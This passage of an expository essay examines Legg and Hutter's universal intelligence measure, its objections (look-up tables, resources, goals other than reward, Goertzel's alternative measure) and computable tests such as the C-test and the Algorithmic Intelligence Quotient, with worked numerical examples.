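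Legg and Hutter weight environments by the length of their description because Occam's razor concerns how likely a description of the world is to be true. They don't give extra weight to difficult environments, though that might seem more natural. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, so a very complex environment can still be perfectly easy. For example, an environment could have an intricate set of relations between actions and observations but give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An environment that gives every agent the same amount of reward raises all scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

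The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) criticise this use of the razor in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome judging decisions over a wide range of environments, but they object that "simplicity" is vague and say they know of no serious foundation for believing simpler environments more likely. The charge of vagueness is weak against Legg and Hutter, because K is exact for any fixed reference machine. The lack of a foundation is a more serious problem. For the total to be finite, the weights must eventually shrink along any list of environments, but this doesn't determine which environments should come first. The choice of reference machine also affects that order.

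*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. The first claim is true, since only finitely many environments have a complexity of 100 bits or less, and infinitely many have more. The second is less certain. Each extra bit halves the weight of an environment, but it can also nearly double the number of environments, so their combined weight may shrink slowly. Environments above some level of complexity must hardly affect the score, but whether 100 bits is high enough depends on the reference machine.

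### Ranking some simple agents

Legg and Hutter test the formula against intuition by ranking a few agents. Apart from agents that try to do badly, the lowest is a *random agent*, which chooses every action by chance. It fails to exploit even the simplest patterns, though it still gets some reward in environments that give reward regardless of its actions.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low. It would earn high reward in an environment that rewards winning at chess, but that environment has a tiny weight because it is complex. If the shortest program for the environment took 400 bits, perfect play would add less than 10^−120 to the score. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

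Deep Blue's low score makes sense if intelligence means generality. But a program that could only learn to continue the sequence 0000… would score higher than Deep Blue because the environments it can handle have much shorter programs, even though few people would call it more intelligent.

The remaining agents in the ranking all learn. The *table-keeper* records the average reward that has followed each combination of observation and action. It chooses the action with the highest average 90% of the time and a random action otherwise, so with two actions available it takes the highest-average action in 95% of steps. The *memory agent* does the same but also takes account of the last two actions and percepts. The *planner* has the same memory but maximises the sum of the next two rewards instead of just the next one.

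Legg and Hutter describe an environment that shows the benefit of memory. It has two actions and no observations. At step k the agent receives a reward of 2^−k if its action differs from the previous one, and nothing otherwise. The first step has no previous action, so perfect alternation earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.5. The random agent changes its action half the time and earns 0.25. The table-keeper has no record of its previous action, so it can only settle on a favourite action. It then changes action in only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of steps and earns about 0.048. The memory agent can learn to alternate, and it then earns 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

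Planning helps in another of their environments, a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can go left to rest, which gives a reward of 2^−(k+4) at step k, or go right to climb, which gives no reward. From the top, it slides down at the next step whatever it does and receives a reward of 2^−k. Always resting gives a total reward of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

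According to Legg and Hutter, the table-keeper and the memory agent both choose to rest because they look only at the next reward. They climb by accident 5% of the time, which brings their total to about 0.082. The planner compares resting twice, which yields 3/32 of 2^−k, with climbing and then sliding, which yields 1/2 of 2^−k. It chooses to climb and earns about 0.324, given a 5% chance of resting by accident. The random agent climbs half the time and earns 0.225.

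So the table-keeper does worse than the random agent in both environments. Legg and Hutter rank it higher because they expect it to do better in almost all others. A third, simpler environment shows how this works. In it, going left always gives a reward of 2^−k and going right gives none. Suppose these three environments are the only ones, with complexities of 2 bits for the one that always rewards going left, 3 for alternation and 5 for the slide, though real programs would be longer. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

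| Agent | Left pays | Alternation | Slide | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.163 |
| Table-keeper | 0.950 | 0.048 | 0.082 | 0.246 |
| Memory agent | 0.950 | 0.475 | 0.082 | 0.299 |
| Planner | 0.950 | 0.475 | 0.324 | 0.307 |
| AIXI | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.198 | 0.319 |

The totals follow Legg and Hutter's ranking. The table-keeper overtakes the random agent only because of the simplest environment. Memory then adds about 0.053 to the score. Planning adds less, about 0.008, mainly because the slide has only a quarter of the weight of alternation.

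These figures assume that the three learners already behave at the first step as they would after learning. AIXI, by contrast, has to find out which environment it is in. It goes left first, and the reward it receives (1/2, 0 or 1/32) identifies the environment. From then on it acts perfectly. It loses reward only on the slide, where it rests for one step before it starts to climb. An agent that knew the environment in advance would score 0.323, so AIXI loses very little reward here by not knowing it.

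The same environments show why learning speed matters to the score. In the alternation environment, half of the available reward comes at step 2. An agent that discovers the pattern after five steps can still earn at most about 0.031, and one that takes ten steps can earn only about 0.001. Other environments give their reward later and leave more time to learn, but each has a limited total, so a slow learner always risks missing some of it.

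Legg and Hutter acknowledge that more sophisticated agents are usually hard to rank by theory, and they don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, and some learning algorithms might do better than people across environments in general.

No program can calculate Υ exactly, because K is incomputable. Legg and Hutter defend using an incomputable definition by comparing it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is strictly random if it has no regularity of any kind, which no finite set of tests can establish. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. Legg later addressed the problem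 of a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

### Look-up tables and understanding

Υ depends only on what an agent does. The philosopher Ned Block had already objected to judging intelligence by behavior alone, as the Turing test does. In that test, a machine has to convince human judges in a typed conversation that it is a person. Block described a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table of questions and answers. It would pass the test, but it doesn't seem to have any intelligence of its own.

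Block's argument also applies to Υ. Each environment has a limited total reward, so almost all of AIXI's expected reward arrives within a finite number of steps. The possible actions and percepts are also finite, so a finite table could list what AIXI would do after every history up to that point. A large enough table can therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a table would be absurdly large. With ten possible percepts, it would need about 10^99 entries to cover just 100 steps.

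Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, saying they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, because either way it can solve a huge range of problems. David Dowe, by contrast, proposed that the Turing test also require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude Block's table. Υ can't include such a requirement because it scores only policies.

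John Searle's Chinese room raises a similar problem about understanding. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but uses written rules to answer Chinese symbols with other symbols. People outside receive sensible answers, although the person inside understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that a computer could appear intelligent without understanding anything.

Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it has no practical importance, and they don't see how one would define it. If it does make a difference in some well-defined situation, Υ already includes that situation and so partly measures understanding. They apply the same argument to consciousness, emotion and creativity, and expect creativity to help an agent adapt.

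This doesn't refute Searle, who could agree that Υ measures performance but deny that performance is intelligence. Legg and Hutter aim to build powerful and flexible machines, and performance may be all that matters for that purpose. Their dilemma also works less well for an agent's own goals. A goal other than reward often does affect performance, but by lowering the score, even if the agent pursues that goal brilliantly.

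### Limited time and computing power

Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection make efficiency part of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. By these definitions AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, would hardly count as intelligent.

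Legg and Hutter consider it either superfluous or wrong to include limited resources in a definition of intelligence. If every possible agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. They add that people don't usually judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

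The rat is a good example for brain size but a weaker one for time. In the formal model, the environment does not advance until the agent acts, however long the agent takes. A chess player who needs a century for each move would have the same Υ as one who plays the same moves in seconds. Ordinary judgements of intelligence and many intelligence tests, however, take speed into account.

Legg and Hutter say that getting the most intelligence from each unit of computing is a key goal of AI research, but they treat this efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence. Υ is higher for agents that use data efficiently, though, because an agent that learns from fewer steps earns more reward.

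### Intelligence and power

Taken on its own, the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments seems to make rich people more intelligent, since a billion dollars would help almost anyone achieve almost any goal, in any country and any job, at least in the past century. Physical strength and political office raise the same problem. Money, strength and office are all forms of power, which can be described as the ability to achieve goals from a particular position in a particular world.

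The formula separates intelligence from power by scoring a policy in every environment from the beginning. The policy brings its way of choosing actions into each environment, but no wealth. If an environment gives the agent a billion dollars at the start, every policy gets the same billion. Suppose a careful policy earns a reward of 0.9 in an environment that begins with a fortune and 0.3 in one that begins with debts, while a careless policy earns 0.6 and 0.1. The careless policy with a fortune earns twice as much as the careful policy with debts. But Υ scores both policies in both environments, and the careful one earns more in each.

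An agent can therefore have either power or intelligence without the other. A foolish heir is powerful but not intelligent. AIXI is intelligent, but in an environment where rewards don't depend on actions, it has no power and receives exactly as much reward as the random agent.

Gaining power can still raise a score if the power leads to reward. For example, climbing a playground slide gives no reward in itself, but it puts the agent in a position to get more reward than it would by resting. An agent that can recognise and reach such positions in many environments will have a high Υ. Reaching them does not raise Υ if the agent never collects any reward.

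This separation depends on the boundary between agent and environment. Money clearly belongs to the environment and a learning algorithm to the agent, but charm is harder to place. Knowing what to say is part of a policy, while an attractive face is part of the world in which the policy acts. In a human being both depend on the same body, and the formula can be applied only after someone has decided where the agent ends. This decision can matter a great deal for computing power. If a company buys faster computers and uses them to run a better policy, the purchase raises the agent's Υ, although the same money left in the bank would not have changed it.

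## 2007–2012: the objection that the measure recognises only one goal

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition allows goals of any kind, but the formula for Υ counts only reward. They chose reward so that a tester could set any agent a new task without using language, as a trainer does by giving a dog treats for different tricks.

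Testing intelligence with rewards works on a dog that wants treats. Legg and Hutter warn that animal tests devised by humans may be biased towards human senses, movements and motivations. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses. The formula avoids favouring particular senses, since an observation can be any kind of signal. But it still favours one motivation, because an agent can reliably score well only if it wants reward.

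### The argument and its premises

The objection is that Υ underrates intelligent agents that want something else. Its premises are:

1. Two agents are equally intelligent if they are equally good at working out how their environments behave and at choosing actions that achieve their goals, whatever those goals are.
2. An agent can be as good at both as any reward-seeker and still have a goal other than reward.
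3. Υ depends only on how much reward a policy is expected to earn.
4. An agent with another goal gives up reward when its goal requires it, and so can earn less than an equally good reward-seeker.

It follows that Υ can give different scores to equally intelligent agents.

Premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 4 requires environments in which reward conflicts with the other goal, and many computable environments meet that condition. Premise 2 is also hard to deny, because AIXI's method of predicting and planning could be used to maximise something other than reward. Researchers later described versions of AIXI with other goals.

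In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter give an extreme example, which they call AIXI's twin sister. This agent has AIXI's beliefs about its environment but chooses the actions with the lowest expected reward. It has to predict and plan as well as AIXI does, yet it gets the lowest possible score, below even the random agent. In their version of the measure, replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a reward minimiser into a reward maximiser, so scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high. Legg and Hutter had set such agents aside in 2007 as "actively trying to perform badly", but the twin performs badly only at the tester's goal.

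Defenders of the measure therefore have to either reject premise 1 or argue that the conflict in premise 4 doesn't matter much.

### A light and a reward

In each of four equally weighted environments, the agent makes a single choice between left and right. One action turns on a light and one gives a reward of 1. These may be the same action or different ones, which gives four combinations, one for each environment. Before choosing, the agent receives an observation that shows what each action does.

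A reward-seeker uses the observation to choose the rewarded action and scores 1. A light-seeker uses the observation equally well and gets its light in all four environments, but its action is rewarded in only two of them, so it scores 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin also scores 1/2, as does one that always goes left regardless of the observation.

| Agent | Average reward | How often the light comes on |
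|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | 1 | 1/2 |
| Light-seeker | 1/2 | 1 |
| Coin-tosser | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always left | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward-avoider | 0 | 1/2 |

Becoming better at getting the light wouldn't help. Suppose the light-seeker picks the right action for the light with probability q. Its expected reward is q where the light and the reward go together and 1 − q where they don't, so its score is

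½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

at every level of skill.

The universal prior might not weight the environments equally. If the ones where light and reward go together had two thirds of the weight, the light-seeker's score would be 1/3 + q/3, which rises from 1/2 for guessing to 2/3 for perfect skill. If they had only one third, the score would be 2/3 − q/3, which falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The light-seeker would then score lower the better it became at getting what it wants. (A theorem in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) concerns the related case of agents that ignore reward altogether.)

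Υ doesn't give a high score to every agent that pursues its goal well, even though every goal that a program can check is rewarded in some computable environment. Two of the four environments reward turning on the light and the other two reward leaving it off, so an agent must switch between these aims, depending on which one is rewarded, to get a high score.

Legg and Hutter justify Deep Blue's low score by pointing out that it would be useless if the rules of chess changed. The light-seeker, however, would read the new observation if its environment changed and go on getting its light. It is general across environments and specialised only in its goal. A low Υ could therefore mean either that an agent can handle few environments or that it has a narrow goal.

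### Agents that take on new goals

A defender of Υ could reject premise 1 and count readiness to take on new goals as part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter say a tester must be able to inform an agent of its goal. The requirement makes sense for people who want to build useful machines. Someone buying a household robot would have little use for one that only turned on lights, and would be right to rank it no higher than a coin-tosser.

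Legg and Hutter set out to define something broader than usefulness to a tester, though. They write that a concept of intelligence "should not be limited to any particular set of senses, environments or goals". If Υ is meant only for agents that take on assigned goals, it measures a combination of an agent's skill at getting what it wants and its desire for what the tester offers, and an agent may have much of one and little of the other.

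Psychologists who test people try to separate ability from motivation. Suppose a child marks the answers to a multiple-choice intelligence test so that they form a neat zigzag down the page. The child would score about as well as someone guessing, but a psychologist who noticed the pattern would discard the result rather than conclude that the child can't reason. The child may well have the ability to answer correctly, and Legg and Hutter's definition does refer to an ability. But their formula scores a policy, which specifies only what an agent would do after every history, not what it could do if it wanted to.

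### Reward as a means to another goal

Many people work for money only because it buys things they care about. A clever light-seeker might likewise collect reward to get more light. If capable agents generally did this, their other goals would make little difference to their Υ scores.

Whether the light-seeker takes the reward depends on the environment. In the formal model, a reward is just a number, and it affects later percepts only if the environment's program makes them depend on it. Suppose that in all four environments the light also stays on for ten further steps if the agent takes the reward, and the agent knows this from the initial observation. Refusing the reward could gain one step of light at most and would lose ten. The light-seeker therefore takes the reward every time and scores 1.

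But other programs that are about as simple give ten extra steps of light only if the agent refuses the reward. In those, the light-seeker refuses every time and scores 0. If both versions have the same weight, its average score is again 1/2. So Υ would reflect a light-seeker's skill only if the simpler environments tended to make reward useful for getting light, and the definition doesn't guarantee that they do.

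The reply works better for tests that are part of a larger world. A job applicant may find an aptitude test tedious and still try hard, because the result affects who gets the job. But under Υ, each environment is the agent's whole world, and the final score has no effect inside it.

### Ability without practical consequences

Legg and Hutter also argue that intelligence has no practical consequence unless it is used to pursue a goal. This argument doesn't extend to intelligence that never shows up as reward, because that intelligence can still have a practical consequence, such as a light coming on. Anyone who watched the light could soon distinguish the light-seeker from the coin-tosser. The light-seeker would turn it on ten times out of ten, while the coin-tosser would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so.

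The light-seeker also meets Legg and Hutter's condition of having an objective that it actively pursues by interacting with its environment. Their argument supports the claim that an agent needs some goal before anyone can observe its intelligence, but not that this goal has to be reward. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) goes further and calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals at all.

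An observer does have to think of watching the light, and might not know what to watch if an agent's goal were stranger. One can also invent a goal to fit any behaviour, for example by saying that the coin-tosser wanted to do exactly what it did. Measures proposed from 2018 onward try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. A tester who uses reward doesn't have to infer the goal, which is a real but only practical advantage.

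### Scoring each agent by its own goal

If the tester knows an agent's goal, the obvious fix is to score the agent by that goal. Legg and Hutter's idea of a separate goal system comes close to this. If the tester supplies the goal system, every agent's score stays the same. But a goal system could also belong to the agent without being under its control, much as people can't decide what causes them pain. A goal system that rewarded light would give the light-seeker a score of 1.

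Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason against this repair. He explains that Legg and Hutter's measure covers only agents whose utility is the environment's reward, so that it doesn't favour agents merely for having high utility values. Under the repair, an agent with a utility of 1 for every possible history would get the maximum score whatever it did.

The numbers would also be partly arbitrary, because different utility functions can represent the same preferences. Suppose one light-seeker assigns a utility of 1 to light and 0 to darkness, while another assigns 1 to light and 0.5 to darkness. They would make the same choices, even between gambles. But if a coin toss decided whether each got light or darkness, the first would have an average utility of 0.5 and the second 0.75.

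A tester could remove that difference by rescaling scores so that the best achievable result in each environment counts as 1 and the worst as 0, but this wouldn't make all goals equally hard. The player of the coin game who only wants to guess 2 every time would still get a perfect score without learning anything about the coins. An agent that wanted to prove difficult theorems might score low despite being far more capable.

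The best argument for using reward is that it sets every agent the same tasks, so the scores are comparable. Hibbard makes a related distinction. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, the utility function is part of the problem an agent has to solve, whereas in the study of ethical AI it is part of the agent's design and therefore part of the solution. A measure built for reinforcement learning will thus count a different utility function as a failure to solve the problem.

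### Goertzel's weights for goals and environments

A measure could average over many goals instead of using reward alone or each agent's own goal. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed such a measure and called it *pragmatic general intelligence*. The measure develops his 1993 definition of intelligence, which he repeats in *Intelligence, Mind*, as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment.

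Goertzel was less concerned with the light-seeker than with finding a measure closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which are partly general and partly specialised for certain environments and goals. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe argue that any general intelligence with limited resources will be such a mixture, with structures that reflect the tasks and environments in which it developed.

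In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel writes the measure as

Π(π) = Σ(μ, g, T) ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, |T|) × V(π, μ, g, T).

Here g is a goal, which Goertzel defines as a function that turns a stretch of history into a reward, and T is the interval during which the agent has that goal. The environment μ has weight ν(μ), which doesn't have to come from the universal prior. The weight of the goal in that environment is γ(g, μ), which is unrelated to the discount factor γ. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over an interval of length |T|, and 0 if it doesn't. For example, three moves are too few to judge whether someone has played a good game of chess. V is the total reward the agent is expected to earn for the goal during the interval.

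The formula adds up all the suitable intervals without shrinking weights, so the total can be infinite. Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where the total is finite. Legg and Hutter didn't need this restriction because they had limited the total reward in each environment.

A more important difference is that Goertzel's agent receives the goal as an extra input. In Legg and Hutter's model, the agent has to work out from its rewards what the tester wants, and a low score may only mean that it was slow to do so. Goertzel's measure reduces this problem for any agent that can interpret the goals it receives.

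### Does averaging help an agent with one goal?

The light example can also test Goertzel's measure. There are two equally likely environments, one where left turns on the light and one where right does. The agent again receives an observation that shows which environment it is in. The two possible goals are "light on" and "light off", and success at either gives a reward of 1. The *goal-follower* in the table pursues whichever goal it receives, while the *light-seeker* ignores its goal and always turns on the light.

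| Agent | Π with equal weights | Π with 90% of the weight on "light on" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-follower | 1 | 1 |
| Light-seeker | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging over goals with equal weights doesn't help the light-seeker, which succeeds completely at one goal, fails completely at the other, and so scores the same as the coin-tosser. With 90% of the weight on its own goal it would score 0.9, but with only 10% it would score 0.1, well below the coin-tosser. Its skill is the same in every case, and the score changes only because the evaluator gives its goal a different weight.

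Goertzel separately measures an agent's *intellectual breadth* by how evenly its success is spread over the contexts in which it succeeds, where a context is a combination of environment, goal and interval. The result is an entropy, equal to log₂ n bits when success is spread equally over n contexts. With equal weights and equal use of computing resources, the goal-follower has a breadth of 2 bits because it succeeds in all four combinations of environment and goal. The coin-tosser is equally mediocre in all four, so it also has 2 bits and the measure does not distinguish it from the goal-follower. The light-seeker succeeds in only two and has 1 bit.

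Breadth therefore separates the light-seeker from the coin-tosser, but not from the agent that always goes left. That agent never looks at the observation, yet it also succeeds in two combinations: "light on" where left turns on the light, and "light off" where right does. It therefore has the same Π of 0.5 and the same breadth of 1 bit as the light-seeker. Telling the two apart requires knowing *which* combinations each succeeds in and noticing that the light-seeker's share a goal.

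Goertzel also proposed an *efficient* version of his measure, which divides an agent's success by the computing resources it uses. Legg and Hutter had argued for keeping efficiency out of the definition. Dividing by resources can give odd results. If the goal-follower always succeeds but uses ten units of computing, it scores 0.1, while a coin-tosser that succeeds half the time using one unit scores 0.5. Goertzel mentions an alternative that treats success and low resource use as separate objectives to balance, rather than combining them in a ratio.

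He might object that real agents don't resemble the light-seeker. He thinks we shouldn't understand real-world general intelligences as maximising one simple utility function, and he suggests designing early systems to pursue several objectives at once, including growth, choice and human safety. This would reduce the problem, because an agent with several goals of its own can gain credit for each of them, but it would still lose credit for every assigned goal it declines to pursue.

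### Averaging over utility functions

The LessWrong forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* goes further and asks whether utility functions could replace reward entirely. Its author wanted to measure an agent's intelligence without knowing its utility function, and suggested "an average of utility functions weighted by their K-complexity". Presumably simpler utility functions would count for more, as simpler environments do in Υ.

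The suggestion has a mathematical difficulty if the agent doesn't receive the utility functions as an input. Its policy is then the same whichever function the tester uses, and so are the probabilities of the histories h that it produces. Write w(u) for the weight of a utility function u. The weighted average of the expected utilities is

Σ(u) w(u) × E[u(h)] = E[Σ(u) w(u) × u(h)],

where E means the expected value. The sum inside the brackets on the right is itself a utility function. So scoring an agent by an average of many utility functions gives the same result as scoring it by one blended function, and the measure again recognises only one goal.

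For example, suppose one utility function gives 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off, and another does the reverse. If both are equally complex, the blend gives 1/2 to everything, and all agents get the same score. If the description of "light on" is one bit shorter, the blend gives 2/3 to light and 1/3 to darkness. An agent that always keeps the light on then scores 2/3, one that tosses a coin scores 1/2, and one that always keeps it off scores 1/3. The first and last agents are equally skilled, and their scores differ only because one goal has a shorter description.

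Telling the agent which utility function to maximise would avoid the blend, but it would also bring back Goertzel's arrangement, in which the tester assigns goals and the agent must adopt them. This works well for comparing designs that accept any utility function, such as AIXI with its reward replaced, but it doesn't help assess a finished agent that already has its own goal.

A commenter on the post raised a different difficulty, that preferences usually concern states of the world, to which an agent may not have complete access. For example, someone may want a light to be on in a locked room without caring whether they see it. But in Legg and Hutter's theory, an environment only specifies the probabilities of percepts, so it doesn't determine whether an unseen light is on. Hibbard avoids this problem by defining utility over histories of actions and observations, reasoning that an agent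 has no other information about outcomes. His definition can express a wish to see the light on, but not a wish for it to be on when the agent can't see it.

The post's author also disliked the limit on total reward, which seemed unrealistic. A utility function that gives each whole history a number between 0 and 1 would make that limit unnecessary, since there would be no endless series of rewards to add up.

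The post's remaining suggestion concerns the environments in Υ, a great many of which are inconsistent with what people know about the universe. The author proposed updating the weights on data from this universe before testing an agent, to find out how powerful the agent would be here. The same commenter replied that the agent should do this learning itself. Updating the weights would indeed reduce the credit an agent gets for learning from nothing, and it would shift the measure from intelligence towards power in one particular world.

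Data from this universe would also affect the argument that capable agents seek reward as a means to other goals. That argument failed for Υ because worlds where reward brings light could have the same weight as worlds where refusing reward brings light. The data would make those weights unequal. If the reward were money, a light-seeker would have good reason to earn it, since money here buys lamps and electricity. But it would still have no reason to collect a reward that was only a number on a screen.

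## 2008–2018: tests built from the measure

The light-seeker's score was easy to calculate because it acted only once in each of four environments. Υ covers infinitely many environments, lets the agent act forever in each one, and weights them by K, which no program can compute. Testing a real agent requires replacing all three with something finite. Two research groups did so around 2010, making different choices at almost every step.

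### A computable stand-in for K

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote that the key challenge was to find a replacement for K. They pointed to a test that already had one, the *C-test*, which José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, had developed in the late 1990s. Test takers predict the next letter in a series. The answer to a, d, g, j is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x is harder because it interleaves two patterns, and the answer is g. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) report that people's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test.

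The C-test measures complexity with a formula by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that takes 8 steps has a total of 23, while a 15-bit program that takes about a million steps has a total of about 35, so the longer program has the lower total. A search for the lowest total always finishes, unlike a search for K, because it can abandon any program that has run too long to have the lowest total.

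Guessing letters requires no planning, because the guesses don't change the series. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore adapted Levin's formula to interactive environments. Their version adds the logarithm of the longest time the environment's program takes to respond to any action, up to a fixed number of steps. This gives little weight to environments that take hours to respond to each move.

### Environments in which guessing earns nothing

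Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that a test that draws environments at random, with probabilities that match their weights, would keep drawing the same few simple ones. An environment with a complexity of 1 bit would make up half the sample. Many simple environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only *reward-sensitive* environments, where the agent has, at every point, at least two ways of continuing that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. HeavenHell fails this condition because only the agent's first action affects its reward. An environment with permanent mistakes can pass if later actions still affect the reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted to keep such mistakes in the test because many real situations offer no second chance.

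They also dropped Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward. If the total can't exceed 1, the average reward per step shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer. Most of the reward also tends to come in the first few steps, before the subject has learned much. In the new test, each reward lies between −1 and 1, and the score is the average reward per step. The environments must also be *balanced*, meaning that a random agent's expected average reward is zero.

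In one of their examples, a robot sees a row of three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty, and presses one of three buttons, one for each cell. The button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the button for the black ball's cell earns −1, and the button for the empty cell earns 0. The black ball is never in the first cell, and the four remaining arrangements are equally likely. The white ball is in the first cell in two of them, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2. Always pressing the second button or always pressing the third averages −1/4, and pressing at random averages 0. A robot that always presses the button for the white ball's cell averages 1.

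Choosing the number of steps is also a problem, because in a complex environment even an intelligent agent behaves much like a random one until it has seen enough to find the pattern. A short test in hard environments would therefore make every subject look unintelligent, while a long test in easy environments would waste time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapt the test to the subject, starting with short exercises in simple environments and moving to longer exercises in more complex ones as the subject succeeds. They call it an *anytime* test because the tester can stop whenever time runs out, and a longer test gives a better estimate.

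The recommended version takes the subject's speed into account, which Υ does not, while another version ignores speed. A low score on the recommended version and a high score on the other would indicate a slow but intelligent subject.

### People and a program on the same test

Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, gave people and a computer program a simplified version of this test. Each environment is a set of linked cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move around the cells in a repeating pattern. The subject gains reward when sharing a cell with Good and loses reward when sharing one with Evil. To do well, the subject must work out the pattern and move to the cell that Good will enter next.

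The program used *Q-learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of estimates of the reward that will follow each action in each situation. After each step, the program moved the relevant estimate 5% of the way toward the latest evidence. A reward one step later counted for 35% of an immediate one, and a reward two steps later for about 12%, so the program hardly planned ahead. Insa Cabrera had chosen these settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 sessions.

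Insa Cabrera first ran the program without people. In one environment of eight cells, a random agent averaged about 0, and a simple rule of stepping onto Good whenever possible averaged about 0.5. Q-learning eventually reached about 0.625. An "oracle" that could see where Good and Evil were about to move averaged about 0.83. In 300 further environments, with 10,000 steps in each, Q-learning scored lower in more complex environments. He estimated complexity by the compressed length of each environment's description.

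Twenty people then took the test, all doctoral students, researchers or professors from a university department. Each did seven exercises, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. The exercises took 350 steps in total, or about 20 minutes at four seconds a step. Q-learning did exactly the same exercises.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.237 | 0.259 |
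| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

The averages did not differ significantly (P = 0.506), although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 20 people. Both did worse on more complex patterns, which supports using program length as a rough guide to how hard an environment is.

Insa Cabrera suspected that the test was not general enough, though he wrote that he couldn't conclude this. He assumed that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning, so he looked for the cause of the near tie in the test. This is reasonable if the aim is to match the ordinary idea of intelligence. But the result doesn't contradict Legg and Hutter, who had said they didn't know where a human would rank. A test that favours simple patterns may reward something people are not especially good at.

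The details of the comparison also favoured the program. Its settings were tuned to similar environments, and it received a ready-made description of which character was in which cell. People had to find out that the characters mattered and the cell colours didn't, and they could use little of what they already knew. Insa Cabrera suggested that better environments would let subjects build on earlier exercises and deal with other agents. Random generation almost never produces such environments, so one proposal was to fill new environments with the agents that earlier tests had evaluated.

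Legg and Joel Veness offered another explanation for the tie. They suspected that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms. They also thought that this test had moved too far from Υ, because it drew its environments from a narrow class rather than from all the programs of a universal language.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness's test avoids calculating complexity. They generate the program for each environment by choosing bits at random until it is complete. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being chosen, so the sampling already weights programs correctly, and the score is the average reward over the sample. They call this score the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ.

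This saves a lot of computing, since the C-test had to run more than 2 trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single program of 15 symbols. But the tester learns only the length of one program that produces an environment, not how complex the environment is.

The programs are in BF, a minimal language with eight one-character instructions for moving along a tape, changing the number there by 1, reading, writing and repeating. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol. On each turn, the program can read the agent's past actions. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next becomes the observation. Some programs would run forever, so Legg and Veness discarded any that needed more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. About 90% stayed within the limit. An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether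 all its rewards change sign, which gives a random agent an AIQ of zero.

One objection to Υ is that the score depends almost entirely on trivial environments, and the BF sample partly supports this. Almost 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five produced nothing very interesting. But a substantial share had 20 symbols or more (over 60 bits), and Legg and Veness found many of the environments incomprehensible once programs reached 30 symbols.

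They tested six kinds of agent, including Random, which acts by chance, and Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations. Q(0) is ordinary Q-learning. Q(λ) also adjusts the estimates for earlier steps when a reward arrives, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well.

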